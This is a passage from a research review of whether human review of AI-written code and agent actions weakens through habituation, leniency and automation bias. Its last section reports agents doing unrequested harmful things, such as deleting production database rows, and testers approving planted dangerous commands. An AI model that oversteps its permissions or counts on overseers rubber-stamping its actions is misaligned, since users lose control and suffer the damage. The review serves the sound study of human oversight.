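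This is the main reason to expect that better AI code could make the remaining errors harder to catch. If agents make fewer mistakes, a reviewer will read more good changes in a row and learn a little more from each one that close reading finds nothing. The remaining errors may also be subtler, because the agent's own tests have already caught those that crash the program. However, searching a picture takes seconds and has one known target. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes on a change without knowing what kind of fault it might contain may respond differently to rare errors.

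### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer who catches fewer bugs may have become worse at telling good code from bad, or he may be just as good at it but need to feel more suspicious before he objects. Signal detection theory distinguishes a change in ability from a change in willingness to object.

In the theory, each change arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Defective changes arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some good code looks odd and some defective code looks fine. The reviewer objects when his suspicion passes a threshold. His ability to tell good changes from defective ones is the difference in the average suspicion they arouse, and his willingness to object depends on where he sets the threshold.

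Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones, and his suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. His threshold for flagging is then 1.28 standard deviations above the average good change, because 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The average bad change must be 0.84 standard deviations above the threshold for 80% of bad changes to exceed it. The two averages are therefore 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 standard deviations apart.

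He then becomes more lenient, with no change in ability, and flags only 50% of bad changes. His threshold is now at the average bad change, 2.12 above the average good one, and only about 1.7% of good changes exceed it. The table compares him with a reviewer who also catches half of the defects but has lost ability. Each reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective.

| | Bad changes flagged | Good changes flagged | Ability (distance) | Defects caught | False alarms |
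|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 40 | 95 |
| More lenient | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 25 | 16 |
| Less able | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 25 | 95 |

The lenient reviewer misses 15 more defects than before, but his colleagues may think he has improved, since 61% of his objections are now right (25 of 41), up from 30% (40 of 135).

He may also be behaving sensibly. The threshold that minimises the total harm from mistakes rises as defects become rarer, because a larger share of objections would otherwise be false alarms. If his original threshold was best when 5% of changes were defective, his new one is best at about 0.9%, provided that a missed defect and a false alarm each do as much harm as before. About 4 defects now escape per 1,000 changes, down from 10, so the improvement in the code outweighs the effect of his higher threshold. At his old threshold, fewer than 2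 would have escaped. If the team now makes three times as many changes, about 13 defects escape in the time that 10 used to.

However, reviewers may have less reason to hold back with agents. An objection to a colleague's code takes up her afternoon and perhaps some goodwill, while an agent can rewrite its code in minutes. That ought to make reviewers stricter with agents, unless they hold back because they dread reading the next version.

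In the laboratory, rare targets seem mostly to raise people's threshold for reporting one. When Wolfe's group repeated the work with X-ray images of baggage in 2007, searchers who rarely met a target missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Long watches can also reduce people's ability to detect targets. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that this happens when events come quickly and people must compare each one with something held in memory. Code review makes heavy demands on memory, so tired reviewers may well become less able to spot errors as well as less willing to flag them.

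The two problems call for different solutions. Shorter changes or more time might restore a reviewer's ability to spot faults, but a lenient reviewer needs a reason to object more often. Letting software clear the safest work could provide one, because people would then see a higher proportion of faults. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that such sorting may shift radiologists' thresholds without their noticing. Monperrus and Laycock each propose reserving human review for risky changes, which might have the same effect on programmers, although neither makes that argument.

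A rising approval rate (the share of reviews that end in approval) could mean that reviewers have become more lenient, that they have become less able to tell good changes from bad ones, or that the code has improved. To distinguish the first two, a researcher has to know how often reviewers object to good changes as well as to bad ones.

### Warnings and alerts that people stop seeing

Habituation is a decline in attention caused by repeated exposure to similar, mostly harmless items. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, then continued to fall. Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

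Even with habituation, people can keep heeding warnings that they see in daily life. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. For warnings about a website's security certificate, they clicked through 70% in Chrome but 33% in Firefox. The two browsers designed these warnings differently and showed them at different rates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of habituation.

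Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are reasonable, because the alerts are often wrong or irrelevant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

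Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them, especially when many were repeats. But they found no decline over time in acceptance of a newly introduced alert, so uninformative repetition seems to matter more than exposure alone. This applies most directly to automated review tools, whose comments a programmer can dismiss in the same way. A pull request is less like an alert, because reading it is the reviewer's task rather than an interruption.

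### Following the machine's lead

The medical research on automation bias is stronger than any comparable software research from before coding agents. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each X-ray came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

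| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the wrongly labelled images correctly. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answer. The experiment shows that wrong AI labels can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in clinics.

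An AI tool can also mislead people by failing to mark something suspicious. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme as they examined 60 cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The readers detected a median of 71% of these without the tool and 39% with it. With the tool, their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 against 0.47).

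With the tool, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases where it raised a false alarm, compared with 21% unaided. They seem to have dismissed many of its bad markings while treating unmarked images as safe. The closest parallel in software to an unmarked image is a pull request on which an automated reviewer has found nothing wrong. If programmers behave like these readers, the absence of comments would make them less careful than mistaken comments would. However, the study is small, and the tool missed 35% of the cancers in the test set by design.

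People can still do better overall with AI despite automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings were no more common in the AI group. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Their accuracy improved, but narrower attention hurts when the AI points to the wrong place.

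Radiologists can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a reviewer checking an agent's design has to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. A trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases is a little closer to design review. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to take much of its good advice. The trial did not measure why, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever a fluent machine tells them.

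Sánchez also describes an experiment in which 44 physicians reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them erroneous advice, even though they had completed a 20-hour course on AI. All of them had taken the course, so there is no way to tell from the trial whether it helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If that holds in software, reviewers may defer to an agent much as junior programmers have always deferred to senior ones.

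### Skill after exposure to AI

People who rely on a machine may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) drew wide attention to this possibility with a study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the study compared 1,443 of these unassisted examinations, done by 19 experienced doctors before and after the AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

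The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI in London, noted that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. The effects of assistance and workload are also hard to separate in software, where agents help with the work but also create more to review.

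A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
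| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. However, some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would look more like reduced vigilance than lost skill, as if the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark growths on the screen. A programmer who reviews some changes with an AI assistant and others without is in the Polish doctors' position.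 But spotting a growth on a video is a perceptual skill, and neither study can show how a programmer's knowledge of a codebase changes when she stops writing the code.

### Fatigue in code reviewers

Direct measurements in code review are scarce. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found nine studies that used eye tracking, brain imaging, simulation or experiments to examine reviewers' behaviour, such as what triggers a comment and which defects are hard to find. Newer papers often list fatigue as a known problem. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), for example, names decision fatigue as one cause of slower and less effective reviews, but it cites earlier work for this.

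The most useful evidence concerns the order of files. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically, so a file's position has little to do with its importance. *First Come First Served* (2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments than later ones, even after accounting for factors such as the number of added lines. The researchers then had 106 participants review a change with two defects planted in different files, and swapped the positions of those files for half of the participants. Position made no difference for one defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half of the participants had found that defect when its file came first, only about a quarter would have found it when the file came last.

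The experiment measured missed defects in a task that closely resembles real review, which almost none of the psychology research does. The decline could come from tiredness, but people might also skim the last file because they want to finish, or because they have already found one bug and feel they have done their job. The decline happened within a single review, so we can't infer from it how a day or a year of reviewing affects a programmer.

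Physical measurements might eventually help. *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)* describes tracking the eyes of 26 breast-screening readers to measure their fatigue. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) covers a system called iReview that estimates the quality of a code review from the reviewer's heart rate and pupils. It also reports that experts find more errors than novices with less visual effort, which makes it harder to measure scrutiny by eye tracking. An expert who only glances at a diff may have checked it thoroughly or may have stopped checking, and researchers can't tell which without knowing what she missed. Public GitHub records don't show what reviewers missed, but they follow the same reviewers for months, so they are the best available place to look for habituation.

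## Experiments on people judging AI-written work

Researchers who plant errors in a piece of work know exactly which ones people miss, and they can change one feature while keeping the rest the same. Most experiments on AI-written code have changed only what reviewers were told about where the code came from. Few have changed the code itself, although the worry is about its fluency.

The best-known early experiment is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023), which gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. These results are now mainly of historical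 interest, because Codex was far weaker than current models. The experiment also couldn't separate the assistant's mistakes from its users' failure to notice them, so in terms of the formula, the assistant may have raised p, lowered d, or both.

### Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four short pieces of code. Each piece came with a fictional author, either a Level 1 Engineer (a junior title) or a Principal Engineer, and a commit message that said whether AI had helped generate the code. The researchers paired authors and messages with the code at random. After each review, the engineers rated the code and the competence of its author.

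The AI message made no detectable difference. The competence rating was 0.03 standard deviations lower with the message, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. When the author's job title was principal engineer, participants rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher and its author about 0.18 higher.

Earlier studies had found a penalty for using AI. According to Butler and colleagues' summary, Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated AI-assisted engineers as 9% less competent, but that the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft participants used AI to write code, which may be why they didn't penalise others for it. In a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, engineers rejected patches more often when a label attributed them to a machine. That machine supposedly worked alone,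 whereas the Microsoft message presented AI as a human author's tool. The Microsoft result may therefore not apply to pull requests that a coding agent opens by itself, which are closer to the patches in Huang and colleagues' study.

The result also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues analysed ratings and the number of comments, not whether the comments identified the bugs. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. Participants may also have overlooked the AI message. The researchers didn't check how many people had read it, though it had some effect on what participants wrote: 28 of 238 pieces of free-text feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

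Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' decisions with the right answer. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, 385 participants reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, of the kind GitHub lets people accept with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and they accounted for whether the revision was correct.

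Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically significant effect, and the effect of complexity did not clearly differ between labels. The combinations of label and complexity averaged fewer than 100 participants each, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label.

The result for complexity is more informative. Reviewers caught fewer wrong revisions when the code was complex, though they might have caught more if difficulty had made them think harder. Singh and colleagues had predicted this drop because they expected complex code to overload reviewers, who would then rely on quick judgments and on whatever suggestion was in front of them. Reviewers may instead have tried just as hard and failed. In either case, if agents write more complicated changes than people do, d will fall even if no reviewer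 cares who the author is.

### What reviewers look at

Labelling work as AI-written can change how people read it without changing their verdicts. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Highlighted comments marked some blocks of code as the work of a fictional chatbot and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The researchers had taken all the code from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects, so people had written it. Each block carried the label for some participants and not for others.

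Participants spent more time looking at the longer or more complex blocks when these carried the label. They spent about 5 extra seconds (33%) on one 6-line block and about 15 (60%) on one 25-line block. The label made no meaningful difference for very short blocks. It also did not change the length of saccades, the eyes' jumps between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave labelled code more time but not a more thorough review.

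That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. A reviewer who reads a block of code twice at the same pace spends twice as long on it without changing the length of her eye jumps, but most people would say she has examined it more closely. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code tended to find more bugs. In their own study, Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score whether participants found them, so the results can't show whether the extra seconds helped.

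The label also included a prompt as well as the author. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt, either to check whether the code did what was asked or to understand its purpose. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into comparing the code with the prompt. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, reviewers of an agent's code have no standard for judging it. A visible prompt partly supplies one, but reviewers don't usually see the prompts behind the code they read.

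Older eye-tracking research also found that labels redirect attention. According to a summary by Khojah and colleagues, a 2020 study by Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch. Tang and colleagues (2024) watched developers check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who knew the code came from an AI searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. However, Tang's participants were repairing the code, which requires engagement that approving it does not.

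In interviews after the session, 20 of Khojah's participants said the label had not changed what they looked for. The other 12 had changed their criteria. Those who trusted AI tended to expect sound logic, so they concentrated on style and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. If a label makes some reviewers check the logic more carefully and others less, the average may not change, which could be one reason larger experiments find no effect.

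### Why a label cannot test fluency

Suppose two groups of reviewers receive the same code for the web shop's fallback to its old database, with the same description, but one group is told that an AI wrote it and the other that a colleague did. If one group catches the error more often, the reason must be what its members believe about the author. A label experiment like this deliberately keeps fluency constant, including how tidy the code looks and how convincing its description is, so it can't measure fluency's effect.

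Let d(belief, text) be the share of defects that reviewers catch, given who they believe wrote the work and what it looks like. For equally serious defects, the change from a colleague's code to an agent's code has two parts:

label effect = d(AI, agent's text) − d(human, agent's text)

text effect = d(human, agent's text) − d(human, colleague's text)

The total change in the share of defects reviewers catch is the sum of two effects, that of the code's polish and that of knowing an agent wrote it. In an example with invented numbers, reviewers catch 60% of the defects in a colleague's ordinary code. In an agent's more polished code, they catch 40% if they think a colleague wrote it and 45% if they know an agent did, because the label makes them warier. The share falls by 15 percentage points overall, but an experiment that changed only the label on the agent's code would show a gain of 5.

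Agarwal and colleagues' theory describes two opposing effects, polish and distrust, and label experiments test only distrust. The lack of a label effect at Microsoft or in Singh and colleagues' experiment is therefore not evidence against the claim that polish lowers scrutiny. Label experiments also test distrust under imperfect conditions, since all the code in Khojah's study and most of the code in Butler's was written by humans. A label might have a stronger effect on code that already looks machine-made.

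### Longer and more confident answers

Experiments that vary the text people judge mostly come from outside software. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For 179 participants, the researchers varied the explanation that came with each answer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Different participants saw different versions for the same question.

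Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the analysis found moderate evidence that there was no real difference. In signal detection terms, longer explanations raised participants' threshold for objecting to an answer without changing their ability to tell right from wrong.

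This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that a longer answer can lead people to trust it more than they should. However, the participants could do little to check the content. They mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who judged trivia were told not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answer, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Length may influence programmers less, since they can run the code or trace what it does, or more, since a longer change leaves them less time to do either.

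Tone also affected people's judgment. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal estimate of its chance of being right, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording is therefore useful when it reflects how reliable an answer is, while extra length that adds no such information only makes people more confident.

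*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and tone of AI responses separately. The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions, read an AI response, and then judged again. Detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while plain ones had a single citation and a single fact. The tone was hesitant, neutral or emphatic. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic ones changed how strongly people held their beliefs but were less effective at getting them to change sides, so a more confident tone does not necessarily persuade more people.

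The AI was right about every factual claim in this experiment, and participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63% to 80% after they read its responses. The study shows that detail persuades people, but it can't show that detail stops them from noticing errors, because there were no factual errors to notice. The detailed responses also contained more evidence, which can reasonably change someone's mind.

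In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and conclusion by GPT-5, and asked whether the AI's response was correct. The researchers had planted errors in seven of the responses by changing the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the analysis. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often participants judged the responses correctly.

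| | Short response | Medium response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |
| AI was right | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |

Participants accepted most of the wrong conclusions in both short and long responses, even though the analysis just above contradicted them. Careful reading alone should have exposed these errors. Some participants commented in writing that the reasoning seemed fine until a sudden switch at the end, although overall they tended to go along with the conclusion.

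The apparent advantage of medium length is much less certain. Friedman and colleagues let the AI produce responses of 42 to 150 words and sorted them into three groups afterwards, instead of writing each response in three lengths, so the groups contain different problems. Each group has only two or three of the seven wrong responses, so one unusually transparent problem could produce the peak at medium length. The confidence intervals also overlap (36% to 71% for medium responses, 17% to 49% for long ones).

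*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives a possible reason for these patterns. People who evaluated AI answers in the study relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. The study describes how people judged answers but does not isolate the effect of any one cue.

### Programmers who judged AI-written assertions

Of the experiments that vary the accompanying text, the one closest to code review is about assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point in the program and raises an error if it isn't. Some researchers hope that programmers could review a few assertions about what a program should do instead of reading all of an AI's code. This would work only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

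Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each was asked to judge ten assertions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about short functions. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who did better.

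One function returned the items two lists shared, with no duplicates. A wrong assertion about it looked sensible but kept duplicates from the first list, so it would raise an error even when the function worked. Only 10% of those who saw that assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version as correct.

Overall, the programmers flagged 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. On the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers' suspicion, wrong assertions aroused only about 0.6 standard deviations more suspicion than correct ones, compared with 2.12 for the invented reviewer, so the programmers were poor at telling them apart. They also leaned towards accepting assertions, since their threshold for flagging was about twice as high as the midpoint between the two averages. The calculation is only a rough guide because it pools people and functions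 that differed a good deal.

Programmers who correctly rejected a wrong assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten people to think aloud while they worked. When these participants tested an assertion with an example that would make it fail, they usually already suspected a problem and wanted to confirm it. Some of the extra time may therefore have been a result of suspecting an error rather than the reason programmers caught it. If so, telling everyone to spend another 26 seconds would help less than the averages suggest.

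The researchers also varied the comment that explained each assertion in plain English. Some participants saw an accurate comment, some saw none, and others saw one that was wrong, too strict or incomplete. Accurate comments slowed people by about 20 seconds but did not significantly improve their accuracy. With incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were significantly less accurate than with accurate ones and more confident than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale up to 5). They were also less accurate than with no comment (54% against 63%), but this difference may be due to chance.

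This resembles the finding about longer explanations, except that these participants could work out the answer by reading the code. A coding agent's pull request also comes with a plain-English description, and one that leaves something out might make a reviewer more confident without helping them judge the code. But the evidence for harm is modest. The difference between incomplete and accurate comments was only just statistically significant, and Kaufman and Murali did not correct for making several comparisons. The functions were small exercises, and half of the assertions were wrong, far more than a reviewer would normally expect.

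### The missing experiment

To find out whether fluent output weakens review, researchers would have to give reviewers the same defects in plain and polished versions of the same change. They would start with real changes, some with a planted defect and most without, and write each in several forms. One form might have plain names, few comments and a terse description, and another tidy formatting, full comments and a confident summary. Tests would confirm that all versions of a change behave identically, including any faults. The researchers would vary length separately, by adding material that does not affect the program's behaviour. Every version would carry the same label.

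An agent's real code and a person's contain different mistakes, so an experiment needs to do more than compare how well people review each. If reviewers caught fewer problems in the AI's code, they might just be worse at spotting the kinds that AI produces. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automated checkers over large collections of both kinds of code. In the human-written Python, more than 56% of the problems concerned interfaces, the points where one piece of code uses another, while the AI-written code had a different mix of problems.

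The researchers would also have to measure how easy each version is to read instead of assuming that AI writing is always smoother. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human-written articles with versions rewritten by a language model. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted that the rewrites, which were shorter, would take slightly less time to read overall but more time per word on average. A text can therefore be more fluent by one measure and less fluent by another. The study didn't measure people reading the articles, and the pattern may not hold for code.

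The experiment would mainly measure how many defects reviewers miss and how many good changes they reject, which together would distinguish leniency from a lost ability to tell good changes from bad ones. Reviewers would need a realistic workload, with a queue of changes, other work to do, and few defects to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about labels that disclose AI authorship, which researchers have tested mostly on short fragments in a laboratory. It recommends testing disclosure with a team's actual tools and queues, since large changes and persistent backlogs may alter how people respond over time. That test would vary the label, however, so it would not show the effect of polish.

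As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to combine all of this. Kaufman and Murali come closest, because they kept the same assertion and varied the explanation around it, but did not vary the code's polish or give people a realistic queue. Singh and colleagues varied the code's complexity, which differs from polish and may work against it.

One likely reason is the reviewer time required. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the defects in plain changes and 45% in polished ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 reviews of defective changes in each group. If 5% of changes are defective, that means 3,400 reviews per group, or 6,800 in total. At 40 minutes each, the rough estimate for Google, those reviews would take more than 4,500 hours. The true figure would be higher because reviews by the same person tend to be similar.

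Planting a defect in half of the changes would reduce this to about 450 hours. But reviewers who find a fault in every second change have good reason to keep looking, as Wolfe's baggage searchers did when tools were common. This design might therefore show no effect of polish on alert reviewers, even if polish has a large effect on people who have just approved thirty good changes in a row.

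## Product and company logs: acceptance, approval and output

Companies that make or use coding tools have logs of millions of decisions made by people with normal workloads, which experiments rarely reproduce. But because nobody planted the errors in that code, the logs can show that a programmer accepted it without showing whether that was the right decision.

### What an acceptance rate counts

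Early AI coding assistants showed a suggestion in grey text ahead of the cursor, and the programmer pressed a key to insert it or kept typing to dismiss it. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study of GitHub Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of suggestions, an acceptance rate of about 30%.

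People turned down most of the suggestions they saw, but that doesn't show they read them carefully. A programmer may accept a suggestion because she has checked it, because it looks roughly right, or because she wants to see it in place and run it before she decides. Suppose two programmers get the same 100 suggestions and eventually keep the same 20. One reads each suggestion and accepts only those 20. The other accepts 60, tries them out and deletes 40. Their acceptance rates are 20% and 60%, yet the second programmer probably examined the code more closely. The rate doesn't measure correctness either, because an accepted suggestion counts the same whether it is right or wrong.

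A company can raise its acceptance rate without changing the code developers accept, by hiding suggestions they would probably reject. Jiang and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion, so that an assistant can do this. If a developer would accept 30 of 100 suggestions and the assistant hides 50 of the other 70, the acceptance rate doubles to 60%, but the developer still inserts the same 30 suggestions.

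Jiang and colleagues analysed 66,329 logged decisions to accept or reject suggestions at a large technology company whose own assistant has more than 10,000 installations. Past acceptance strongly predicted future acceptance, both for individual developers and for projects. On data with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, their model predicted the decision correctly 92% of the time. The improvement they report implies that a general-purpose language model was correct only about 49% of the time, no better than chance.

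Past acceptance might predict acceptance because some people accept code out of habit, but it could equally be because some developers do routine work that the assistant handles well. The other leading predictor was the version of the code editor. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions, although the company confirmed that newer versions generally came with newer AI models. If acceptance tracked quality, one would expect the reverse. Perhaps people with newer versions had come to expect more, or did different work.

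### Agents that ask permission

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

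We can infer little about how carefully users review commands from the approval rate alone. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who inspects every command perfectly and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Users who approve 97% are rejecting more commands than that user would, perhaps because they don't like how the agent is doing the task.

The same number may therefore reflect earned trust. Users have seen the agent issue many harmless commands, so they have reason to stop checking each one, yet they still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets an automatic check handle approvals for all his own coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews a pull request for him. This is close to what Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro recommend, with the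 stops at the consequential points. However, a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully.

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are so broad that they let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users could be doing this because they are tired of clicking or because they have come to trust the agent.

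Anthropic also studied the question more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automatic classifier that Anthropic was about to replace the prompts with blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only 6 testers rejected a command that the classifier would have allowed.

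Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not report how often testers rejected safe commands. The testers could therefore have become more lenient or less able to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. For example, if they rejected 3% of safe commands early on, the bell-curve model used earlier implies that dangerous commands aroused about 0.93 standard deviations more suspicion than safe ones. If they still rejected 3% of safe commands late in the session, that gap had shrunk to about 0.24, and they could barely tell the commands apart. But the gap was still 0.93 if they rejected only 0.5% of safe commands by then, in which case they had only become more reluctant to object.

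There are other reasons for caution. The people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. The testers also had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, because none of the files were theirs, so someone working on her own company's live database would probably do better than 13.6%. And Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to replace the prompts. Still, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which they presumably would not have done if they had been reading the prompts.

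Fatigue and earned trust may be the same process. A user who has learned that prompts are almost always harmless may stop reading them and miss the rare harmful one, much as Wolfe's baggage searchers missed rare tools. The experiment covers single sessions, so it does not show whether people become more or less careful over months of using an agent.

Anthropic's records of real use provide a rough measure of harm. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions with automatic checks. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, but the comparison provides no evidence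 that clicking through prompts offered much protection.

### How much of the extra code gets released

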